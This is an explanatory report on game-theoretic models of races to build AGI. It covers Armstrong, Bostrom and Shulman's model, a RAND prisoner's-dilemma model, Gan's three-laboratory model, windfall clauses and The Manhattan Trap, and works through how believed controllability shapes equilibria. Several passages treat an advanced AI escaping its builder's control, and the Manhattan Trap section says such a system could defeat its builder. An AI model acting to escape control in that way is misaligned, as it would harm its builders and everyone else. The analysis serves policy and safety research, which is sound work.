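# How beliefs about controlling advanced AI shape formal models of AI races

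## How a race model works and where belief about control enters it

A race model uses game theory to describe rivals who can reach a powerful technology sooner if they take fewer precautions. In AI race models, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, usually the United States and China, compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is a system that could do most or all of the thinking that matters to an economy or an army, and ASI is a system far better than people at that work. Whoever gets there first may gain a lasting economic and military lead, but a careless builder may create a system that escapes its control and harms everyone, including the builder. Papers in this field call that outcome disaster, catastrophe, ruin or loss of control, with much the same meaning.

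Most of these models include a probability that a fully careful builder keeps control of its system, though some implicitly set it at 100 per cent. Nobody knows the true probability, so players act on what they believe it to be. This belief is *q*, the *believed controllability* of the system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states decide based on their perception of the danger, which may differ from the actual danger. A government with *q* near 1 thinks enough care will almost certainly keep the system under control, while one with *q* at 0.4 thinks even the most careful builder would probably fail. Whether the two governments race differently depends on the rest of the model.

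### The parts of a race model

Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) with the first formal model of the race to build advanced AI. Its parts recur in most later models. Each team has a capability, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every possible precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its system first.

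That subtraction assumes that precautions slow development, and the rest of the model depends on this assumption. There is some support for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a firm which delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is both faster and easier than building it safely. But the assumption may not always hold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, concedes that hurried development might cause small accidents, a public backlash and then a slower race, a possibility that modellers mostly set aside.

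Papers differ in how finely players can choose their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues allow any value of s. Roussel and colleagues think governments in practice face a choice between two policies, so they let a state either pause (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85). Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers.

Only the winner's system affects the outcome, usually because the modeller assumes that the first advanced AI system can block or defeat any later one. The winner either keeps control of its system or loses it, so each player faces three possible outcomes: its own safe win, a rival's safe win, or loss of control. A player's payoff is usually 1 for its own safe win, 0 for loss of control, and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win, where *e* is the *enmity* between the players. At *e* = 0 a player does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it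 considers a rival's safe win as bad as loss of control.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of keeping control equals s, so a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. This amounts to fixing q at 1 in the notation used here. The natural way to relax this assumption is to make the chance of control q times s. A team with q = 0.7 that takes half the possible precautions then expects to keep control 35 per cent of the time.

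Another number, the *status-quo value* *v*, is what each player gets if nobody builds. Many models omit this value because in them somebody always builds. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, and their players choose only between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Such a model can represent a more careful race, but not a decision to call the race off.

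### What AI races inherit from patent races

Economists modelled races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In patent-race models, firms spend money on research, the first to succeed collects the reward for the invention, and the others get an imitator's share or nothing. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) is an early example. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the history of these models in *Racing to Ruin*. Early models related market structure to how intensively firms did research. Later ones let firms observe each other's progress, so that a leader could pre-empt its rivals, a follower could leapfrog the leader, and a firm too far behind could become discouraged.

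*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) distinguishes AI races from patent races by how much a firm can lose. In the standard models, a firm can lose no more than it invested in the project, whereas an AGI that escapes control ruins winner and loser alike. This reduces the value of waiting. A firm in a risky patent race may do well to hold back and let a rival make the expensive mistake, but in an AI race that mistake also harms the firm that held back.

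Recent models represent this shared hazard in several ways. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms scale up a technology, and the more advanced firm's level determines the arrival rate of an event that would permanently end both firms' profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has two firms choose a speed at every moment, and the danger starts once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each laboratory its own frontier, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys every laboratory's stake. With three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because it has only its own stake to lose. Economists call this an externality, a harm that one party causes and others bear. Pollution is the usual example, but here, unusually, the laboratory that creates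 the hazard is just as exposed to it as the others.

### Equilibrium, dilemma and assurance

Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left for the other shop would sit alone. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium doesn't have to be good for any of the players.

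The *prisoner's dilemma* is the famous example of a game whose equilibrium is bad for both players. According to Abraham and colleagues, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. The police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept silent than if they both betrayed. In a race with this structure, racing is best for each player whether or not the rival races, so the only equilibrium is that both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

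In an *assurance game*, each player prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, but both players prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they argue that competition for superintelligence has this form. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses the older name stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together.

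A treaty's design depends on which of the two games the players are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the other is honest, so the treaty needs penalties. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat an honest partner, but each needs good evidence that its partner is honest.

It is hard to tell from what people say which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh recount a question put to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Would he call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it? "I think so," he said. If he meant it, his answer fits an assurance game, in which each player is willing to pause if the others do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, added "I would prefer that", which fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in that game also prefer a general pause but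 race anyway.

### A worked game: build or hold

The game in this section was constructed for this report. It reduces the race to one simultaneous decision, in which two players each choose whether to build the system or hold.

- If nobody builds, each player gets v.
- If one player builds alone, nobody is chasing it and it takes every precaution. It gets q, and the player who held gets (1 − e)q.
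- If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and for the moment suppose that both still take every precaution. A safe outcome is worth 1 half the time and 1 − e the other half, which averages to 1 − e/2. Each player therefore gets q(1 − e/2).

With v = 0.5 and e = 0.8, a rival's safe win is worth 0.2, well below the status quo but better than disaster, and a joint race is worth 0.6q. Three values of q give three different games.

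| q | Both hold | Build while rival holds | Hold while rival builds | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 | Assurance game |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 | Both prefer the race |

At q = 0.4 the players are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds, holding yields 0.50 and building yields 0.40. If the rival builds, building yields 0.24 and holding yields 0.08. At q = 0.7 building alone yields 0.70, which is more than the 0.50 from mutual restraint, so building is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Both players build and get 0.42 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both held. At q = 0.9 the dilemma disappears, because each player expects 0.54 from the race and only 0.50 from mutual restraint, so neither would want even a perfectly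 enforceable treaty. The LessWrong post calls this case Deadlock.

A mutual hold stops being stable when q exceeds v, here 0.5, because a lone builder then expects more than the status quo. The race becomes better than mutual restraint when q(1 − e/2) exceeds v, here at a q of about 0.83. Enmity does not affect the boundary at q = v, because dreading a rival's victory gives a player no reason to break a hold that the rival is keeping. In the LessWrong post, whose game is the most similar published one, the point at which the dilemma turns into a stag hunt likewise does not depend on how bad it is to lose.

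Whether mutual restraint can last also depends on how bad disaster is, which v measures. Setting v at 0.5 means that disaster lies as far below the status quo as a safe win lies above it. That is a mild view of a catastrophe that might include human extinction. The LessWrong post considers a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and finds that a 10 per cent chance of losing control is enough to make an agreement workable. Such a player has v = 0.9 on the scale used here and, as before, mutual restraint can last as long as q is below v. Because the boundaries move with v, the three values of q in the table should not be read as forecasts.

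Of the three cases, deadlock depends most on the model's assumptions. It can occur only if an even gamble between one's own safe win and the rival's is better than the status quo, which is impossible when enmity is strong enough (at e = 1 and v = 0.5, the gamble does not break even at any value of q short of certainty). Deadlock cannot arise in the model of Abraham and colleagues, because joint acceleration there adds a risk for both countries and no shared benefit. The boundary between dilemma and assurance is less sensitive to assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division in a much richer model, in which firms earn profits continuously and decide when to stop for good. At low risk, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, while at high risk it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

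These results depend on the governments' beliefs about the chance of control, which can differ from the true chance. Two governments that both put q at 0.9 will race, which is reasonable given that belief, and each will expect a payoff of 0.54. If the true chance is 0.4, the expected payoff for each is actually 0.24.

### When the race itself lowers safety

So far the joint race has cost no precautions, which is generous to racing. Suppose instead that competition pushes both builders down to a safety level s, while a lone builder still takes every precaution. Building alongside a rival is now worth sq(1 − e/2), and holding while the rival builds is still worth (1 − e)q. Holding alone is the better choice when

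(1 − e)q > sq(1 − e/2).

Both sides contain q, so it divides out and leaves

s < (1 − e)/(1 − e/2).

With e = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so a player should stand aside only if joining in would remove more than two thirds of the precautions. With milder enmity, e = 0.5, the right-hand side rises to two thirds, and at e = 1 it falls to zero. Believed controllability decides whether mutual restraint can last, but it doesn't affect whether players should hold back alone, whether they think control is 90 per cent likely or 10 per cent likely.

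This assumes that a rival racing alone would be careful. If it would cut the same corners without competition, holding back alone is never the better choice when enmity is above zero. The lower safety level in a race can also eliminate Deadlock. With the numbers above, if racing removes more than a sixth of the precautions, there is no value of q at which both players prefer a race to mutual restraint.

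Because the hazard is shared, pessimism about control gives a player no reason to stand aside. Some models make the risk private instead. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that costs only themselves, and the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also exposed people to private risk only. If the disaster in the build-or-hold game is made private, again with full precautions, a builder who loses control gets 0 and the other player keeps the status quo. At q = 0.3, holding while the rival builds is then worth 0.41 and building alongside it about 0.36. With these numbers, a player does better by holding at any q below about 0.38, whatever the rival does. This is the patent-race logic of letting the other firm make the mistake, and it no longer applies when the mistake harms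 everyone.

Tan draws a much darker conclusion from the same mechanism. In the model, two players are already racing and must decide when to deploy. The loss from a catastrophe enters both players' payoffs in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision, and a bigger catastrophe does not hold them back. The result above concerns the likelihood of disaster rather than its size, but the reasoning is similar, because a danger that a player faces whether it builds or holds does not affect its choice between them.

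The build-or-hold game supports Tan only if the rival is building, in which case q drops out. If the rival is holding, a player's own restraint prevents the disaster, and q counts in full. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players take the rival's acceleration as given. So they disagree about whether a rival who has started can still be brought to stop, which can't be settled by algebra.

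### Three beliefs that people run together

The belief that a technology is decisive is one of three separate beliefs that each enter the model at a different place. People arguing about racing often treat this one belief as if it settled the matter.

One belief is that the system will be powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". His claim is about stakes, and higher stakes change the game only if they increase the gain from a safe win and the loss from disaster by different proportions. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 points more than the status quo and disaster 10 points less, so that v = 0.5. If the technology becomes twice as powerful and both differences double to 20, v is still 0.5, the enmity e is unchanged, and the players are in the same game.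 A reader of the post argued that greater power might affect the two unequally, since the gain from a safe win could match or exceed the loss from disaster, which would lower v and make a mutual hold harder to keep.

Another belief, q, is that the builder can control the system. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates control from power when she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. Her title illustrates the distinction, since the Trojans took the horse as a prize but did not control what was inside it.

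The remaining belief is that one's *rival* can control the system. Hunter Ash, another writer the post quotes, fears losing to a rival that builds in secret, if "they did achieve decent alignment" (that is, if the system pursues the aims its makers intended). Someone who thinks nobody can control the technology has no reason for this fear and should instead fear a rival's failure, which would be just as deadly as a failure at home. In the build-or-hold game, a player's confidence in itself determines its expected payoff from building alone, and its confidence in the rival determines its expected payoff from holding while the rival builds. The table uses a single q for both, much as Abraham and colleagues give their two countries the same perceptions of risk and reward, but real governments and companies may rate themselves more highly than each other.

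## The case that rivalry erodes safety whatever the teams believe

In the build-or-hold game, two players' beliefs about how controllable a dangerous system is determine whether they can leave it unbuilt. An older and gloomier line of argument starts from the assumption that teams will build in any case. On this view, competition alone determines how many precautions they drop, whether they think the system is easy to control or close to uncontrollable.

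In its strongest form, the argument holds even if every team understands the danger perfectly, agrees with its rivals about it and dreads the outcome, because a precaution protects everybody but slows only the team that takes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this competitive pressure on both companies and governments, which may feel it particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work over the long term.

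### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong and colleagues formalized the argument in a 2013 technical report, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In their model, each of *n* teams draws its capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. As before, the team with the highest score (capability minus s) wins, and it keeps control with probability s.

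The number μ is the *weight of capability*. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1, so when μ is 10, the most capable team usually wins and carelessness helps little. When μ is 0.1, carelessness almost entirely determines who wins.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because a research group knows its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. (They also solve versions in which teams know capabilities, and find them more dangerous.) They find the equilibrium in the simplest version by checking whether one team would gain from cutting its safety by a small amount, ε, while the others keep theirs unchanged.

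1. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
2. A team that lowers its safety by ε raises its score by ε, and overtakes any rival that would have beaten it by less than that. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
3. A safe win is worth 1 to the team and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. Either win is safe with probability s, so winning in place of a rival is worth se. The cut gains the team εse/μ.
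4. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε for nothing. This costs it ε/n.
5. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

Where the formula gives a number above 1, teams take every precaution and s is 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

If two teams hate losing as much as they hate disaster (e = 1) and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, which means a 50 per cent risk of disaster. This report's own arithmetic shows how they get there. If both teams take every precaution, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that drops a tenth of its precautions wins 59.5 per cent of the time and keeps control in nine out of ten of those wins, so it expects about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, and each keeps undercutting the other until both are at s = 0.5. At that point, cutting further to 0.4 would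 lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.238, and returning to 0.6 would lower it to 0.243. Neither team moves, although each now expects half of what it did at the start.

The formula makes it easy to see what happens with other numbers.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Safety level (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
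| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they reduce the chance that a team's own carelessness will matter. With five teams, each expects to win a fifth of the time, so four times out of five its precautions would have protected nobody. Extra teams don't make overtaking any easier, since the gain in step 2 is ε/μ for any n.

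The two rows with zero risk show that competition does not always reduce safety. Whenever μ is at least en, it does no damage, and two teams with mild enmity take every precaution. The model establishes that rivalry can erode safety among teams that behave sensibly, but how far it does so depends on quantities that nobody has measured, and it is not obvious what μ would correspond to in a real laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly recommend ways to change those quantities, such as merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research where risk-taking brings little advantage.

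In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result about the number of competitors with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. They also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway.

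### Why a shared belief about control drops out

The following extension of the model, in which even full precautions can fail, is this report's own and does not appear in any of the papers.

Suppose every team shares the same believed controllability q, so that a winner keeps control with probability qs. Winning in place of a rival is now worth qse, because a safe outcome is that much less likely whoever wins. A cut of ε in safety now lowers the chance of control by qε, so it costs qε/n. At equilibrium

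qse/μ = q/n,

and q divides out. The safety level is still μ/(en).

Pessimism affects a team in two ways that offset each other exactly. A team that doubts anyone can control the system expects to gain less from overtaking its rival, because winning would probably lead to disaster. It also sees less benefit in being careful, since its precautions would probably fail. In the two-team example, both teams therefore settle at s = 0.5 whether they believe q is 0.9 or 0.4. If they are right about q, the risk of disaster is 55 per cent when q is 0.9 and 80 per cent when it is 0.4.

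How *bad* disaster would be does affect behaviour. Let disaster be worth −C instead of 0. Winning in place of a rival is still worth se, because disaster is equally bad for a team whoever causes it. But a cut in safety now replaces a win worth 1 with a loss of C, so it costs ε(1 + C)/n, and the equilibrium becomes

s = μ(1 + C)/(en), again with a ceiling of 1.

In the two-team example, C = 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75, and C = 1 raises it to 1. Adding q to this version makes no difference, because q still multiplies both sides. Armstrong and colleagues already account for the severity of disaster, because they measure enmity relative to it. A team that comes to regard disaster as worse behaves as if its enmity had fallen from e to e/(1 + C).

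This is compatible with Tan's finding that players do not hold back, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Tan's players cannot escape the catastrophe by holding back, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the winner's precautions can prevent the disaster, so a team that might win has a reason to care how bad it would be.

The cancelling also depends on the form of the belief. With a chance of control of qs, a team that takes no precautions always loses control. Some people think instead that even a careless builder might be lucky. Suppose the chance of control is *a* with no precautions and rises in a straight line to q with all of them. The same steps (again this report's own working) give

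s = μ/(en) − a/(q − a), with a floor of 0.

In the two-team example with q = 1, raising a from 0 to 0.2 lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance that the winner keeps control falls from 50 to 40 per cent, even though a higher a makes control more likely at a given safety level. The claim that beliefs about control make no difference is therefore too broad. It holds for a shared belief about how often the best efforts succeed, but teams that share a belief that precautions are largely unnecessary drop more of them.

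Both results also assume that no team can decline to build. If a model lets teams pause, a shared q matters again, because teams then compare the payoff from building with a payoff that is not multiplied by q.

### Two countries, haste and timelines

Abraham and colleagues criticise the model of Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out why anyone invests in the race. RAND announced Abraham and colleagues' report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, on 4 December in a newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

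In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war.

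If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses c. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c anyway. Accelerating too then brings the same gain with no further loss, so a country should always accelerate when its rival does, however dangerous it thinks haste is. This result resembles the cancelling of q, and it is the part of the RAND model that best supports the pessimistic view.

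The rest of the model supports it less than the report's title suggests. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, they are in an assurance game, where a shared baseline pace is also an equilibrium. With illustrative values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the boundary is at c = 1.2. Suppose the two governments believe that haste adds ten percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 12 to each of them, slightly more than the prize for being first. Then c = 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which is already at the boundary. If they expect a much worse catastrophe, with the same added risk, they are no longer in the dilemma. To stay in it, they must believe that haste adds very little danger, that a catastrophe would be fairly mild, or that being first is worth vastly more than being second.

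Oddly, the payoffs also subtract c from both countries even when the careful one wins. That makes sense for some dangers, such as a war that the race provokes, but not for loss of control of the winning system, because one country's haste doesn't make the other's system less safe. If c applies only when an accelerating country wins, then by this report's own working, a country facing an accelerating rival does better to accelerate too only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > xc. With the numbers above, a country that puts c above 4 does better to keep to the baseline pace whatever its rival does.

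Beliefs about timelines enter when Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again and again. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries then collect an interim return from the less advanced AI they have built. Write r for a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline and r′ for its return when it accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race, a shared baseline pace is stable when

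((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r − r′.

With c = 0.5 and the same illustrative values, the bracket is 0.7. Steady development then has to earn about 0.08 more per round than accelerating alone if the countries think AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and 0.7 more if they think the chance is 50 per cent. So two governments can agree about the danger and still race because both think AGI is close. Countries that can react to each other do better, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. When AGI is distant enough, that threat can sustain the baseline pace, provided that each country can detect a breach and that interim returns are higher when both develop steadily than when both accelerate.

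The RAND model therefore gives a good deal of influence to beliefs about the danger of haste, the advantage of being first, how much speed helps, and how soon AGI will arrive. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation would become possible if the rivals agreed that the risks were larger than the first-mover advantage. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The pessimistic view is left with its claim about a race already under way, in which neither side believes that the other will slow down.

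### Three laboratories and a hazard each only partly counts

Gan tries to measure how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule. His model covers the *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and each laboratory chooses the share for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability.

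In the model, racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the work to 69 months and lower the probability to 5.8 per cent. The research would still finish with so small a share because computing power in the model doubles every six months.

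Gan compares the two cases by asking how much safety a laboratory demands in return for one more month of delay. He counts safety in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent (that is, by 0.0025), which just makes up for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory demands

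Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the laboratories have at stake, and κ is the *contest sensitivity*, which measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning that prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

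Of that 8.3 per cent, 0.25 percentage points come from the ordinary loss due to delay, 0.5 from the hazard that each laboratory takes only partly into account, and the remaining 7.5 from competition for the prize. At κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of each of its two rivals wins 55 per cent of the time.

To see how much of the *risk* each force explains, Gan removes them one at a time.

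| What drives the laboratories | Capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and partly counted hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Partly counted hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(This report calculated the 37 months from Gan's formula.) If Gan removes the contest first, risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all of its own hazard, risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 per cent over the two orders, and it would be wrong to quote the 91 per cent alone. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third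 of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a rule for all. If one laboratory cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Reserving a quarter of all computing power for safety research doesn't remove the pressure to race either. Racing laboratories still face a 53.6 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule with the same reserve.

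The main weakness of these results is that Gan assumes the racing speed. He takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then chooses the value of κ that makes this share their best choice. At that speed, a month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3 per cent. The cost of delay and the partly counted hazard can explain only 0.75 of this, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. He more or less acknowledges that this is a remainder, and nothing in the calculation measures how strongly customers or investors reward a head start. The results are sensitive to the strength of the contest. With half the contest sensitivity, the laboratories take 29 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent. With twice the sensitivity,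 they put everything they can into capability research and the probability is 81 per cent.

This way of fitting the model also hides the influence of belief. In Gan's model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, a shared view of the danger does not cancel out. The more dangerous the laboratories think the takeoff is, the more safety they gain from a month of delay, while the amount they demand for waiting stays the same, so they should go more slowly. But Gan fixes the racing speed in advance, so when he lowers the danger, the strength of the contest has to change instead. At a full-speed probability of catastrophe of 25 per cent, a month is worth only 1.7 per cent, and a contest roughly an eighth as strong (this report's arithmetic) would produce the same race. The contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 per cent,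 the laboratories would go faster than Gan assumes even without a contest.

Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. He reasonably thinks the figure should be higher for a full-speed takeoff. But from the outside, laboratories that race because they think the danger is small would look exactly like laboratories that race because the prize is irresistible. Observing a race therefore can't establish that rivalry would have produced it whatever the laboratories believed.

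### Making the prize smaller

If enmity drives the erosion of safety, one remedy is to reduce the prize for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit-sharing to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to give a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own profits, so the model uses *d* for the loss they feel when money goes to the causes, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

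Every firm values the donated money equally, whoever wins the race. Only the rest is worth competing for, and effective enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The clause also multiplies the payoffs of both the winner and the losers by 1 − τd. Bova and colleagues point out that this common factor does not affect behaviour. A shared q cancels out in a similar way.

In the two-team example with e = 1 and μ = 1, a pledge of half the profits with d = 0.4 lowers effective enmity to 0.625. Safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, although it may have to give away half of its winnings. These figures are also this report's own. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain even from pledging everything, which removes enmity and guarantees full safety. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, they gain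 from such a pledge as long as d is no higher than 0.4. Firms should be willing to accept more such pledges as the race becomes more dangerous.

Other models give similar results. When Gan halves the prize's share of the stakes and keeps the contest sensitivity fixed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. In Tan's model, rational players deploy despite an expected loss under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Giving the loser a large enough share of the prize eliminates this region, as does imposing a large enough private liability for unsafe deployment.

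In practice, competitors may not believe the promise. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up anything alone. But the clause must also bind the winner after the race, and they concede that the winner may by then be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce it. The model also requires a prize that the winner can divide. Profits can be divided, and perhaps market share can too, but a share of the revenue would do little to reassure a government that fears military domination by its rival.

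## The case that fear of losing control can make restraint pay

A windfall clause slows a race by making victory worth less to the winner. Some writers think that fear of the technology could slow a race without any contract. A government that expects an advanced system to escape its builder's control has little to gain from building one first, so it might willingly hold back if it knew its rivals were doing the same. In that case the race is a problem of trust, and pessimists are wrong to assume that somebody will build the system no matter what.

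### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such a programme but argue that they make it self-defeating.

The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that the first state with ASI gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments know this and care above all about survival, which scholars of international relations call defensive realism. If ASI improved military power only gradually, rivals could keep pace, and a government that did not understand ASI's importance would have no reason to hurry.

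Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, beginning with war. A rival that expects ASI to cancel its nuclear deterrent will see the project as a threat to its existence, and may attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not realise what ASI means, but then they are not racing and the US has no reason to start. The US might hide the project, but its energy use, buildings and supply chains would probably give it away. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that the US has no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals have more reason to attack if they can't steal the research, while weak security would let them steal it and erase the American lead.

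The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armies of the superpowers could also defeat its builder, so under the assumption of decisive advantage, loss of control would be about as severe as it could be. Katzke and Futerman think it would also be more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A decisive advantage would probably come only from very rapid progress, because rivals would see a gradual lead coming and either copy it or attack the leader. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one.

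The third danger remains even if the system obeys its makers. The few people who control it, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. By this report's calculation, a state with those payoffs should hold back if it believes the chance of its rival holding back is greater than one in nine.

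The build-or-hold game shows how the trust a state needs depends on its belief about control. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds, holding is the better choice when

p > (qe/2)/(v − q + qe/2).

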